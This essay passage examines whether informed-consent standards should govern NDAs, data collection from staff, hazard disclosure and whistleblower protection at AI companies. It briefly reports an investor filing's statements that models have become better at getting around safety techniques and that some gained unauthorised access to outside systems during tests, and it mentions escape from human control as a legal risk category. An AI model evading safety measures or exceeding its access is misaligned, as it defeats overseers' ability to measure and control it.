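The Common Rule, so called because many US federal agencies share it, puts these principles into regulation. The current version, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), requires an institutional review board to approve most of the studies it covers. Consent must begin with a concise presentation of the "key information" most likely to help someone see why they might or might not want to take part. The rest must help people understand those reasons rather than just list facts. Researchers may not ask, or appear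 to ask, subjects to waive any legal right. They must also tell subjects that they won't lose any benefits they are otherwise entitled to if they refuse or leave.

### Why an engineer normally falls outside

The Common Rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. When an engineer at a private AI company trains a model and tests whether it would help someone build a weapon, the project is usually outside the rule because the company is paying for the work itself. A federal grant would make coverage more likely, and so might a Pentagon contract, although the rule does not count authorised operational activities in support of national security as research. The Food and Drug Administration's own consent rule, *Informed Consent of Human Subjects* (1981) in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers trials of drugs and medical devices even if private companies pay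 for them. A few states also go further than the federal government, including Maryland, which applies the federal standards to all research on people in the state.

Suppose the engineer's project did have federal money. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Training a commercial product may not meet that definition, but a safety evaluation that the company intends to publish probably would. Even then, the engineer would not be a human subject, which the rule defines as a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information. Her tests produce information about a model, and she is the investigator, so she has duties under the rule but is not protected by it.

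The Nuremberg judges considered risks that researchers run themselves. They ruled out experiments likely to kill or disable, "except, perhaps," where the doctors in charge also serve as subjects. An AI researcher who fears that her work could kill many people can't rely on this exception, because people outside the lab have not volunteered.

Extending the Common Rule to private companies would do little for staff who worry about catastrophe. Under the rule, a review board weighing a study's risks should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. The board would assess whether a test might harm its participants, but not whether the finished model might harm everyone else. It would also have no reason to look at staff NDAs.

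### Staff as training data

In April 2026 Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative, which recorded keystrokes and mouse movements on the work computers of its American staff and occasionally took screenshots. Meta wanted to teach AI agents ordinary skills such as using dropdown menus. Staff could not opt out, according to TechTarget's *Meta's AI training with keystrokes*. More than 1,800 of them signed a petition against the program (Mathur, 2026, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*), and some feared they were training their own replacements. In June Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes when doing something sensitive. Then an engineer discovered that people across the company could see the data, which included private conversations. Meta suspended the program, as Washenko (2026) reported on 22 June in *Meta is 'pausing' employee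 tracking program*.

Meta says taking part would be optional if it revived the programme, but it has not explained what it did with the recordings. NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI* reports that a manager said in July that Meta had not used the recordings in its latest models, while Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, called the data more useful than the company had expected. Both statements could be true, since a company can learn from data without training a released model on it.

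Meta's staff agree to monitoring of their work devices when they join, as Biometric Update's *Meta tracks employee keystroke data for agentic AI model training* points out, so the company could claim that they had already consented. But someone who agreed years ago probably thought the monitoring was for security or misconduct, and could hardly have foreseen that the company would want to train AI to do their job. The Common Rule requires researchers who collect identifiable private information to tell people whether it might be used in later studies once identifying details are removed, but no such rule applied to Meta.

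MediaPost's *Musk Reportedly Used Employees' Biometric Data To Train xAI Companion*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, says that a company lawyer told xAI staff at a meeting in April 2025 that the company would need their biometric data, including their faces and voices, to teach its avatars to act like people. According to Gizmodo, xAI told them that "such data is a job requirement to advance xAI's mission". About three months later xAI launched Ani, an anime girlfriend whom users can dress in lingerie, and some employees who had given their data were reportedly dismayed at how sexualised she was. Under the Common Rule, people must receive the information that a reasonable person would want before deciding, and most people would want to know that they were helping to build a sexual companion.

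In 2026 xAI managers instead promised $420 to employees who handed over their tax returns to improve the Grok chatbot. Months later the company had not paid, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly owes quite a few of his employees $420* (2026). This was closer to a free choice, because staff could apparently say no and the sum was too small to overwhelm anyone's judgement. The failure to pay is still a serious fault, because the employees agreed on terms that the company did not keep. A joint tax return also shows a spouse's income, and the spouse may not have known about the offer. In August 2026 Elon Musk, who runs both xAI and SpaceX, told SpaceX staff that Grok would learn from internal company data, including their own contributions (Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026)).

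People can become data sources without working for an AI company. IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI* (2026) describes brokers who offer six-figure sums for a firm's internal messages, sometimes giving the firm 48 hours to decide. Google has proposed to pay $10 million for records of Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026 and left behind about 100 million emails. Google says an independent company would remove personal data or strip out identifying details. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, said it is an "ethically gray area" whether consent to data collection at work covers a later sale of that data.

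Workers at an Indian garment factory told the news site Scroll that they had worn head cameras, whose footage can train robots, without giving verbal or written consent. An executive of the robotics data company involved replied that the company had obtained consent "in our own way". IBTimes UK's *'This Is a Dystopian Nightmare'* (2026) also cites workers elsewhere who welcomed the extra pay, so the practice is not always coercive.

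### Testers and trial participants

Many testers spend their days reading or provoking disturbing output from a model. Whether research ethics rules cover them depends on what the company records. If a tester marks a reply as violent, the data describe the reply, so the tester is a worker whose protections come from employment law and any trauma waiver. If the company also measures how the material affects the tester's sleep or mood, it is collecting data about the tester, who becomes a research subject. The tester could suffer the same harm in both cases, which suggests that the definition of a research subject is a poor guide to who needs protection.

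Trials that test whether AI helps people with dangerous tasks clearly have human subjects. In a study that OpenAI published in January 2024, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students attempted tasks related to making a biological threat. Some had only the internet, while others also had GPT-4, and the researchers scored each person's performance. A company that runs such a trial with its own money usually has no federal duty to put it before a review board, though it may choose to. If its own employees take part, a poor score could embarrass them in front of people who decide their promotions.

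These participants may also have to sign an NDA, because the results could help a criminal. Under the Common Rule, where it applies, researchers could ask them to keep the dangerous details secret, but could not include a clause that made them give up a legal right, such as the right to sue over an injury.

### Whether an employee can refuse

The Common Rule requires extra safeguards for people who are vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, such as children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making capacity and people who are economically or educationally disadvantaged. It does not mention employees, but its list is only illustrative, so a review board may decide that a company's staff are vulnerable too. Good Clinical Practice, the international standard for drug trials, explicitly counts pharmaceutical industry employees among those who may volunteer because they fear retaliation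 from their seniors. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, if a possible participant depends on the researcher, someone independent of that relationship should ask for consent. An xAI employee who heard about the avatars from the company's lawyer did not have this protection.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) recognises consent only if it is freely given and can be withdrawn at any time. In 2020 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, advised that employees are unlikely to be able to refuse their employer without fearing the consequences. It said consent could be valid if, for example, a film crew is coming to an office and staff who don't want to appear in the background get equivalent desks elsewhere until filming ends. Meta's US staff had no such alternative when the company tracked their clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents,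 and Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Canada, warned that the programme would probably break the GDPR in Europe (The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents*).

A company usually can't solve the problem by getting more signatures. In 2019 the Greek regulator fined PwC's Greek business €150,000, partly because it had asked staff to consent to data processing that it was really carrying out on other legal grounds. An employer in Europe normally has to show that it needs the data for a legitimate purpose and that the employee's interests do not outweigh that purpose. This protects staff better than a form they can't refuse, but an employer can sometimes process their data over their objections.

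A current dispute will test how far this reaches beyond employees. On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four EU countries against Scale AI, whose Outlier platform pays freelancers to produce training data. *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports allegations that up to 19 trackers follow workers and that the company repeatedly demands face checks. Four workers asked for copies of their data and, according to the complaints, received no answer. Scale AI replied that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them, and no regulator has found that it did anything wrong (Popular AI, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, 2026). Disclosure and agreement would considerably strengthen its defence in an American contract case. Under the GDPR, regulators may also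 ask whether workers could have refused the face checks without losing access to paid work.

The GDPR does not free a European employee from an NDA, because it protects information about her, not information that belongs to the company.

### An NDA against the three elements

**Information.** A new hire can't learn a lab's secrets before promising to keep them. The Belmont commission faced a similar problem with studies that would fail if subjects knew everything in advance. It allowed researchers to withhold information if this was truly necessary, if no undisclosed risk was more than minimal, and if they planned to debrief subjects afterwards where appropriate. It also warned against confusing disclosures that would ruin the research with those that would merely inconvenience the researcher. By that standard, a lab may withhold its training methods from an applicant, but it has no good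 reason to be vague about how long the duty of confidentiality lasts, whether it covers criticism, the possible consequences of a breach, or which reports the law protects.

The condition about hidden risks is harder to meet. An engineer may discover after a year that the work is more dangerous than she thought, and that her non-disclosure agreement stops her from telling anyone outside. Nobody could have described that danger to her on her first day. For such cases, the Common Rule has researchers promise, where appropriate, to tell subjects about significant new findings that may affect their willingness to continue. The engineer can resign when she learns of the danger, but she is still bound by her promise of secrecy.

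**Comprehension.** The Belmont commission made investigators responsible for checking that subjects had understood, and thought that this obligation grew with the risk. It suggested oral or written tests in some cases. OpenAI's arbitration agreement puts the responsibility on the applicant instead. People often skip or misread long terms, so having the signer declare that she has understood is a poor substitute for asking her. Most lab agreements would therefore fail on this element, even where the signer understands every word, because the company has not checked whether she does.

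**Voluntariness.** The commission distinguished coercion, an overt threat of harm made to obtain compliance, from undue influence, an offer of an excessive or improper reward to obtain it. Making a job conditional on an NDA is normally neither. An applicant who refuses to sign loses an opportunity rather than something she already has, and the salary is mostly payment for work. Severance pay in return for silence comes closer to undue influence, particularly for someone who has just lost her job, because the commission thought ordinary inducements could become improper when a person is vulnerable.

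OpenAI's old exit papers would clearly fail the Common Rule's consent requirements, since the company threatened to take back units that staff had already earned. The earlier unit grant agreements would have a consent problem too, because many staff did not know what the release would contain. The release would also fail because the Common Rule bars consent terms that make people give up legal claims.

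### A permission or a promise

One argument for holding NDAs to the standard of informed consent is that the signature serves the same purpose in both. A doctor who experiments on someone without consent wrongs them, and so would a company that silenced a former employee without her agreement. The signature is supposed to make the act acceptable, so it should reflect a real decision. The parties are also similarly unequal. The lab wrote the document and knows roughly what the job will involve, while the new hire knows much less and usually can't change the terms. British law already requires independent advice before a worker signs away most employment claims, so parts of informed consent evidently can work in employment.

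The opposing argument is that a research subject gives permission, whereas an employee makes a promise. A subject can withdraw permission at any time, but a promise of secrecy that an employee could freely withdraw would be useless to a company that had relied on it when sharing its secrets. The employee gets a job in return, while someone who joins a drug trial may get no benefit. It is also normal to promise confidentiality before knowing what the secrets will be, as doctors and lawyers do every day.

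The point about withdrawal seems right, so research ethics can't apply in full to secrecy agreements. But it doesn't excuse poor information or pressure at signing, which undermine a promise as much as they undermine consent to research. The comparison with doctors and lawyers supports the critics more than the companies. In most American states a lawyer may break a client's confidence to prevent a death, and doctors may often warn someone whom a patient seriously threatens. The lifetime clause that Andreas Kirsch published had no such exception for danger.

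How demanding the test should be depends partly on what makes consent valid. The bioethicists Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer argued in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) that consent can be valid even if the subject misunderstood something, as long as the researcher treated them fairly. On this view, a company would have to state the terms plainly and put no improper pressure on staff to accept them, but it would not have to prove that every engineer understood every clause. That is more reasonable, because employers can control how they present a clause but not how carefully someone reads it. OpenAI's exit papers would fail this test too, since they put a lifelong ban on criticism inside a document that staff knew as a release of claims.

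## What must workers be told before they take on dangerous or contested work?

Research ethics rules don't cover most AI staff, but ordinary safety law requires employers in several dangerous trades to tell workers about the hazards. These duties fall short of informed consent, because employers must inform workers but need not ask their permission, and a worker who objects can usually only turn the job down. American law still requires less of companies that hire people to train AI models.

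### Rockets, radiation and chemicals

US law entitles crews on commercial spacecraft to very little information before they are hired. Under 51 U.S.C. 50905, *License applications and requirements*, a company must tell crew members in writing, before it signs any contract to employ them, that the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe for carrying people. Counsel Stack's *Informing crew of risk* (2026) reproduces the matching regulation, 14 CFR 460.9, which adds little. In its draft guidance, *Informed Consent Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, provides a single sentence that a company can give crew members to comply. The FAA encourages but does not require companies to explain that this sentence means the government does not ensure the crew's safety.

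Passengers on the same flight must be told far more than the crew. The company must list every known hazard that could kill or seriously injure them, state that unknown hazards also exist, and give the vehicle's safety record. Passengers can ask questions aloud before they sign a consent form. Congress presumably expected professional crew to learn these things on the job, which may be fair for a test pilot who works with the vehicle every day. Even for passengers, the company can describe hazards in general terms to keep its engineering secret. If it knows of a problem in a rocket engine's turbo pump, it need only tell them that there is a hazard in the propulsion system.

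Radiation workers are better protected. The US regulation *Instruction to workers* (10 CFR 19.12) covers anyone likely to receive more than 100 millirem (1 millisievert) in a year at work. That is 2% of the legal limit for most adult workers and the most that a licensed site may normally give a member of the public. Employers must keep these workers informed about the storage and use of radioactive material, and instruct them in the health effects of exposure, the precautions to take and how to respond to warnings. They must also teach workers to report promptly any condition that could lead to a violation or unnecessary exposure.

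The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recommends in *Occupational Exposure* that employers let workers ask questions, test them, and have them acknowledge in writing that they have understood. AI companies mostly ask only for the signature. Under the NRC's *10 CFR 19, Notices, Instructions, and Reports to Workers*, employers also have to tell each worker about yearly radiation doses above a set threshold. Former workers can request a report too, so the duty to inform continues after the job ends.

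The chemical rule covers many more people. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, requires labels, data sheets and training so that employees can find out which chemicals they handle and what harm those could do. OSHA's *Hazard Communication* (1994) describes this as a "right-to-know". Employers must train people when they start the work and whenever a new kind of hazard enters their work area, according to the U.S. Forest Service's *Hazard Communications*. The rule extends to laboratory employees (OSHA (2007)), so chemists with doctorates get the training too. For AI staff, the repeat training would matter most, because companies often discover a model's dangerous abilities only after training it.

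The chemical rule also lets a manufacturer withhold a chemical's exact identity as a trade secret, but the manufacturer must still disclose the hazards. If a doctor needs the identity in an emergency, the manufacturer has to give it at once and can ask for a confidentiality agreement only afterwards. That agreement may set damages in advance, but only as a reasonable estimate of the likely loss. An AI lab could similarly keep a training method secret while telling the staff who work on a model how that model behaved in safety tests.

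### The right to refuse

Workers who learn of a danger may still have to face it. American law gives them no general right to walk off an unsafe job, as National Law Review notes. OSHA's *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work* lists four conditions for a protected refusal. The worker must have asked the employer to remove the danger, where possible, and must genuinely believe that it is imminent. A reasonable person must agree that there is a real danger of death or serious injury, and there must be too little time to get an inspection. OSHA advises workers to stay on site until the employer orders them to leave, and anyone punished for refusing has 30 days to file a complaint.

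The Alaska Safety Alliance's *Refuse Dangerous Work OSHA Handout* (2024) traces the right to refuse dangerous work to a Supreme Court case, *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980). Two maintenance men at an appliance factory in Ohio refused to step onto a wire screen about 20 feet above the floor. A colleague had fallen through it to his death less than two weeks earlier. Their foreman sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and put reprimands in their files. The Court upheld the regulation that protected them, but noted that the regulation does not require employers to pay people for work they refuse to do.

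Few AI staff could meet these conditions. The psychological harm that data workers suffer usually builds up over months, which leaves enough time to request an inspection. A researcher who fears a future model is worried about a danger that is not imminent and does not mainly threaten her at work.

### The Manhattan Project

The American programme that built the first atomic bombs employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and most of them did not know what they were making. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, young women turned dials to keep meters within range, unaware that the machines were separating uranium. The secrecy also hid much of the hazard, because managers could hardly explain the dangers of a material that workers weren't supposed to know was there. In April 1945, project doctors injected plutonium into Ebb Cade, a construction worker in hospital after a car crash. There is no good evidence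 that he agreed.

The war explains part of this, but officials kept withholding information afterwards for other reasons. In a memo from the late 1940s, an insurance official at the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the project, objected to the release of a study that raised doubts about safety standards. The official feared a "shattering effect on the morale of the employees" and thought unions could use the study to demand extra pay. The memo became widely known in the 1990s, after a presidential committee investigated the government's radiation experiments.

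Congress created a compensation programme for nuclear weapons workers in 2000, 55 years after the Second World War and too late for many of them. In the Act it found that the government and its suppliers had put workers at risk "without their knowledge and consent", and it blamed fears of bad publicity, liability and demands for hazardous-duty pay. Workers with certain illnesses, or their survivors, can receive $150,000, and the programme has paid out well over $20 billion. Most people with cancer must show that radiation at work was at least as likely as not to have caused it, which is difficult when they depend on records their employer kept badly. The law therefore excuses some groups of workers from this proof if officials cannot reconstruct their radiation doses.

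Secrecy also affected people who objected to the purpose of their work. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in late 1944, after he learned that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. He is the only scientist known to have quit the project on moral grounds. He later wrote that he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Unlike the women at the dials, though, he knew enough to make a decision.

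AI researchers are far better informed than the workers at Oak Ridge were, and they can resign and read about the dangers in a newspaper. The insurance memo is a more useful parallel. The secrecy began for good military reasons, but officials then used it to avoid embarrassment and wage claims. A broad confidentiality agreement gives an AI company the same opportunity.

### Trauma forms for moderators

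In December 2019, the outsourcing firm Accenture asked YouTube moderators in Austin, Texas, to sign a statement that the work could harm their mental health and even cause post-traumatic stress disorder. The Verge, a technology news site, published the details the following month. The form also made workers responsible for watching for signs that their health was getting worse. Workers told The Verge that they had to sign to keep their jobs. Accenture replied that it wanted its people to clearly understand the work.

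The warning was accurate, and anyone starting that job ought to hear it. But these moderators were already doing the work, so the form came too late to help them decide whether to take it, and it gave the company a signed record that they knew the risk. Moderators had been suing Facebook over trauma since 2018, and in 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million. It is unclear how much such a form would help an employer in court. Most American claims for injuries at work go through workers' compensation, where a worker's knowledge of the risk is generally no defence. The form would be more useful if the company were accused of failing to warn people.

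The employer's actions beyond collecting signatures are probably a better guide to whom the form serves. The radiation rules combine instruction with a dose limit, monitoring and personal records. YouTube promised in 2018 to limit moderators to four hours of disturbing video a day, but staff in Austin told The Verge that they often had to watch more. A form that warns of trauma does little for workers if the employer exceeds the exposure limit. xAI's waiver about disturbing material raises the same doubt, since its published wording is about what employees accept.

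### What recruits and investors learn

No frontier AI developer has published a statement telling recruits, before they sign, what harm the company thinks the work could do to them or to anyone else. The agreements that have become public cover secrecy, inventions, pay and disputes. A company could be giving recruits such a statement privately, but someone would probably have mentioned it during this year's arguments about AI risk.

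Recruits can hardly miss the general warning that AI could be dangerous. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has said that he and his colleagues "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and he puts the chance above 10% within a decade. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, he also stressed that the risk from current models is low. A recruit may take this as one employee's opinion, and she learns nothing from it about the particular job she is about to accept.

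A company that sells shares to the American public must disclose the main risks to investors in a formal document. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, Anthropic tells buyers to read the section on risk factors before they buy. That section fills 93 of 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts it at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public.

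Some of those pages would interest a recruit at least as much as an investor. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledging that this concern exists "within our organization". The company also says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are may decline as a result. Someone about to join the team that measures alignment would want to know that. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. According to CBS News, Anthropic also told investors that outsiders might pressure employees to share sensitive data, a risk that falls directly on staff.

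Investors and recruits also have different remedies. Investors who lose money because a prospectus left out something important can often sue the company without proving that it meant to mislead them. A recruit who accepts a job after hearing a rosy account of the company's safety work would usually have to prove that somebody lied. Under an SEC rule, a private company that issues more than $10 million of stock to its workers in a year must tell them about the risks of the investment, but it has no matching duty to tell them about the risks of the work.

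Anyone considering a job at Anthropic can read its investor filing, though the risk factors alone would take an average adult nearly five hours. A more serious drawback is that the filing describes harm to the world mainly as a risk to the company. According to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic tells investors that another developer's safety incident could bring a public backlash and regulation that would hurt its business. Shareholders are right to care about that, but a recruit deciding whether to take part would want to know about the incident's victims.

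Chakravorti (2026) makes a similar complaint on behalf of the public in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University who keeps a register of 103 AI risks with Oxfam, writes that many of the people already harmed bore the costs "mostly without consent or return". He proposes that Anthropic also publish a "Public Risk Statement". He notes that Anthropic lists its own candour as a risk, because its public statements about AI "may be used against us in litigation". Lawyers worried about litigation would probably advise against giving every new hire a frank summary of the dangers, which may help explain why none has appeared.

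### Consent to the purpose

Staff can also object to what their work is for, even when it poses no danger to them. In 2018 Google employees learned that the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under a contract called Project Maven. About 4,000 of them signed a petition against it, several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. That August around 1,400 employees signed another letter, about Dragonfly, a secret project to build a censored search engine for China. They wrote that they did "not have the information required to make ethically-informed decisions" about their work, and asked for more transparency and a say in ethical reviews. Google later dropped the project.

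After Project Maven, Google published principles pledging not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025. People who joined in between could reasonably have treated the pledge as part of what they were agreeing to, although it was probably never a term of their contracts. An employee who resigns because her company has changed its purpose can't take back the work she has already done.

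On 27 April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", hours after more than 600 employees publicly asked it to refuse. IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed* (2026) reports that more than 20 of them were directors or vice-presidents. The employees argued that Google could be sure of avoiding harmful uses only if it rejected all classified work. This is partly an argument about information, since staff without a clearance can't find out how a classified customer uses a model. Under the contract, the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight, but Google cannot veto the Pentagon's lawful decisions.

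Many staff did not know that Google was negotiating the contract, according to a researcher quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). The researcher said, "Suddenly, the things I've pushed to improve might be used in very ..." The letter eventually gathered about 1,000 signatures, a quarter of the number in 2018, and Google went ahead. A former employee who had resigned over Maven blamed layoffs for the lower number, and said that Google had made organising harder by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. It could also mean that fewer employees objected, particularly as several rivals had signed similar contracts.

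Some staff at Google DeepMind in London then tried to get a say through a union. In May the Communication Workers Union said that 98% of its members who voted there had backed a bid for recognition. If Google agreed, the union would represent about 1,000 people. DeepMind's staff as a whole had not voted (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). The union asked Google to restore its old pledge, set up an independent ethics body and give each employee the right to refuse to work on a project on moral grounds. Google said the request was at an early stage and that it valued constructive dialogue with employees.

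British abortion law shows how hard it is to define a right to refuse work on grounds of conscience. Under the Abortion Act 1967, nobody with a conscientious objection has to participate in a termination. Two Glasgow midwives who supervised a labour ward argued that this covered delegating and supervising, but in 2014 the UK Supreme Court limited it to hands-on participation. On a similarly narrow reading, a DeepMind engineer could decline to adapt Gemini for a weapons system, but not to improve the general model that the Pentagon also uses. On a broad reading, she could refuse most of her job. The narrow right would probably still be worth having, but it would not satisfy a researcher who worries about how general improvements will be used.

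Outside contributors may know even less about whom they are helping. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians to test AI models. Epoch asked the mathematicians to keep their problems secret so that models could not learn the answers in advance. On 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded it. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, though Epoch said the company had agreed verbally not to train on them.

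Epoch had not systematically told the contributors about its partnership with OpenAI. Its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, explained that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the announcement. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder: "Our mathematicians deserved to know who might have access to their work." Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six significant contributors had not known OpenAI would have access that other companies lacked, and that most of them weren't sure they would have taken part if they had. Six is a small share of the more than 60 mathematicians involved, but the customer's identity evidently mattered to some of them. Epoch had promised to withhold it, so contributors who asked might still not have been told.

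### Risks to people who never agreed

Recruits who are told about every hazard, customer and test result can accept the risks to themselves, but they have no authority to accept risks for anyone else. American safety law often works on this principle. A crew may fly in an uncertified spacecraft after a one-sentence warning, but the FAA won't license a launch unless the company shows that it would not endanger people on the ground. Radiation workers may receive 50 times the dose that a licensed site may normally give to the public.

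If Hubinger's estimate is anywhere near right, the consent of AI staff leaves out almost everyone at risk. Even if 10,000 people at the leading labs had studied the dangers and agreed to them, they would be only about one in 800,000 of the people at risk. The Manhattan Project is again the nearest precedent. Its scientists calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it could not. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said that he would have stopped the work if the chance had been higher than about three in a million. The physicists made that judgement for everybody, in secret. The Army did not warn people living near the first test in New Mexico in July 1945, and afterwards told the press that an ammunition store had exploded. Congress extended compensation to those communities only in 2025.

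One reply is that everyone puts strangers at risk without asking. A driver might kill a pedestrian, but nobody expects her to ask the whole town for consent. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has argued that such risks can be acceptable if they are part of a fair system that also benefits the people exposed to them. AI companies can reasonably say that cures for diseases would benefit everyone. But drivers impose a tiny risk, and they must have a licence, obey speed limits and usually carry insurance. Anthropic, by contrast, told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

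Governments can, to some extent, consent on the public's behalf, as they do when they license a nuclear power station. Elected politicians have heard the warnings about AI and have mostly allowed development to continue, so researchers are not simply acting behind the public's back. But a government's permission means much less if officials don't know what the staff know. A nuclear operator has to show a regulator that its plant is safe before it starts the reactor, whereas AI companies generally need no licence to train a model. Contracts that deter staff from describing a danger therefore weaken government permission, which is the best available substitute for public consent.

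Some researchers argue that leaving would change nothing because a less careful person would take the job. This may be a good reason for an individual to stay, but it doesn't show that the public has agreed to anything, and staff at every competing lab can say the same. Hubinger's point that current models pose little risk is more reassuring about this year's work than about the stronger systems it is meant to produce.

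American law protects some workers who refuse to endanger the public. Under the Seaman's Protection Act, an employer may not punish a sailor for refusing a duty that she reasonably fears would seriously injure her, other sailors or the public, provided she meets OSHA's further conditions. Truck drivers have a similar right to refuse to drive a dangerous vehicle. British law is broader, since it protects employees in any occupation who take appropriate steps to protect themselves "or other persons" from serious and imminent danger. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a case about a chef who refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat, the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "other persons" included the public. A London researcher might rely on that case if she refused to release a model that was about to help someone make a weapon, but she would struggle to call the danger imminent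 if she refused to help train a model that might be dangerous in three years.

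## When does the law protect an employee who warns of a danger?

Most AI staff have no legal right to refuse work they think will endanger the public, so those who object can usually only warn someone. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish workers for certain warnings, but rarely prevent the punishment. Workers normally have to sue or complain to an agency after they are punished, when they may already have lost their jobs.

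Each of these laws defines whom it covers, what they may report, whom they may tell, and what they can claim if the employer retaliates. A worker has to meet all of the first three conditions, and many fail the first. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people who report fraud at companies listed on the stock market. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) write in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the US Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary. Congress widened the law in 2010.

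The table sets out the laws most likely to apply to AI staff, along with S. 1792, a bill that Congress has not passed.

| Law | Who | What they may report | To whom | After retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | All employees | Violations of any federal, state or local law | Government agencies; managers or colleagues who can investigate | Reinstatement, lost pay, a penalty of up to $10,000 |
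| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with the same responsibility who can investigate | Court orders, legal fees |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees, many contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Managers, public bodies | Reinstatement, back pay, a penalty of up to $10,000, sometimes punitive damages |
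| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Violations of law; substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety | Managers, government agencies | Reinstatement, back pay, further damages |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Almost anyone who works for or with the company | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | The company, public authorities, sometimes the public | Remedies set by each country |
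| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Employees, many contractors and agency staff | Danger to health or safety, crimes, breaches of legal duty and some other failures | The employer, a lawyer, a regulator, the press under strict conditions | Compensation with no upper limit |
| S. 1792 (bill) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees |

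Winning a claim depends largely on proof, because employers seldom admit that they are punishing someone for a report. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

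California law makes this kind of dispute easier for the employee. She only has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. Since 2024 the state has also presumed retaliation if the punishment comes within 90 days of the report, though the employer can rebut this. But these rules help only if the law protected the report, and Section 1102.5 does not protect an objection to a risky product unless the employee reasonably thought that the product broke a law.

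### California

LawAI calls section 1102.5 the most important whistleblower law for staff at frontier AI companies, because most of those companies are headquartered in California. It protects an employee who turns out to be wrong if she had reasonable cause to believe she was reporting a violation. It also protects an employee whom the company wrongly suspects of making a report. However, it does not stop an employer from acting against staff who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets, so describing a violation is safer than attaching the source code.

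SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some warnings about dangers even when no law has been broken. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from one of a few causes, which *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff from the evaluator METR, lists as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, autonomous cyberattacks, serious crimes that an AI system commits by itself, and escape from human control. The law applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations.

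The law protects employees who warn of danger only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier draft also covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, a scope that LawAI thought close to ideal. The final version dropped these groups but lowered the threshold from 100 casualties to 50, so it applies to smaller disasters. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the late amendments that narrowed the protection.

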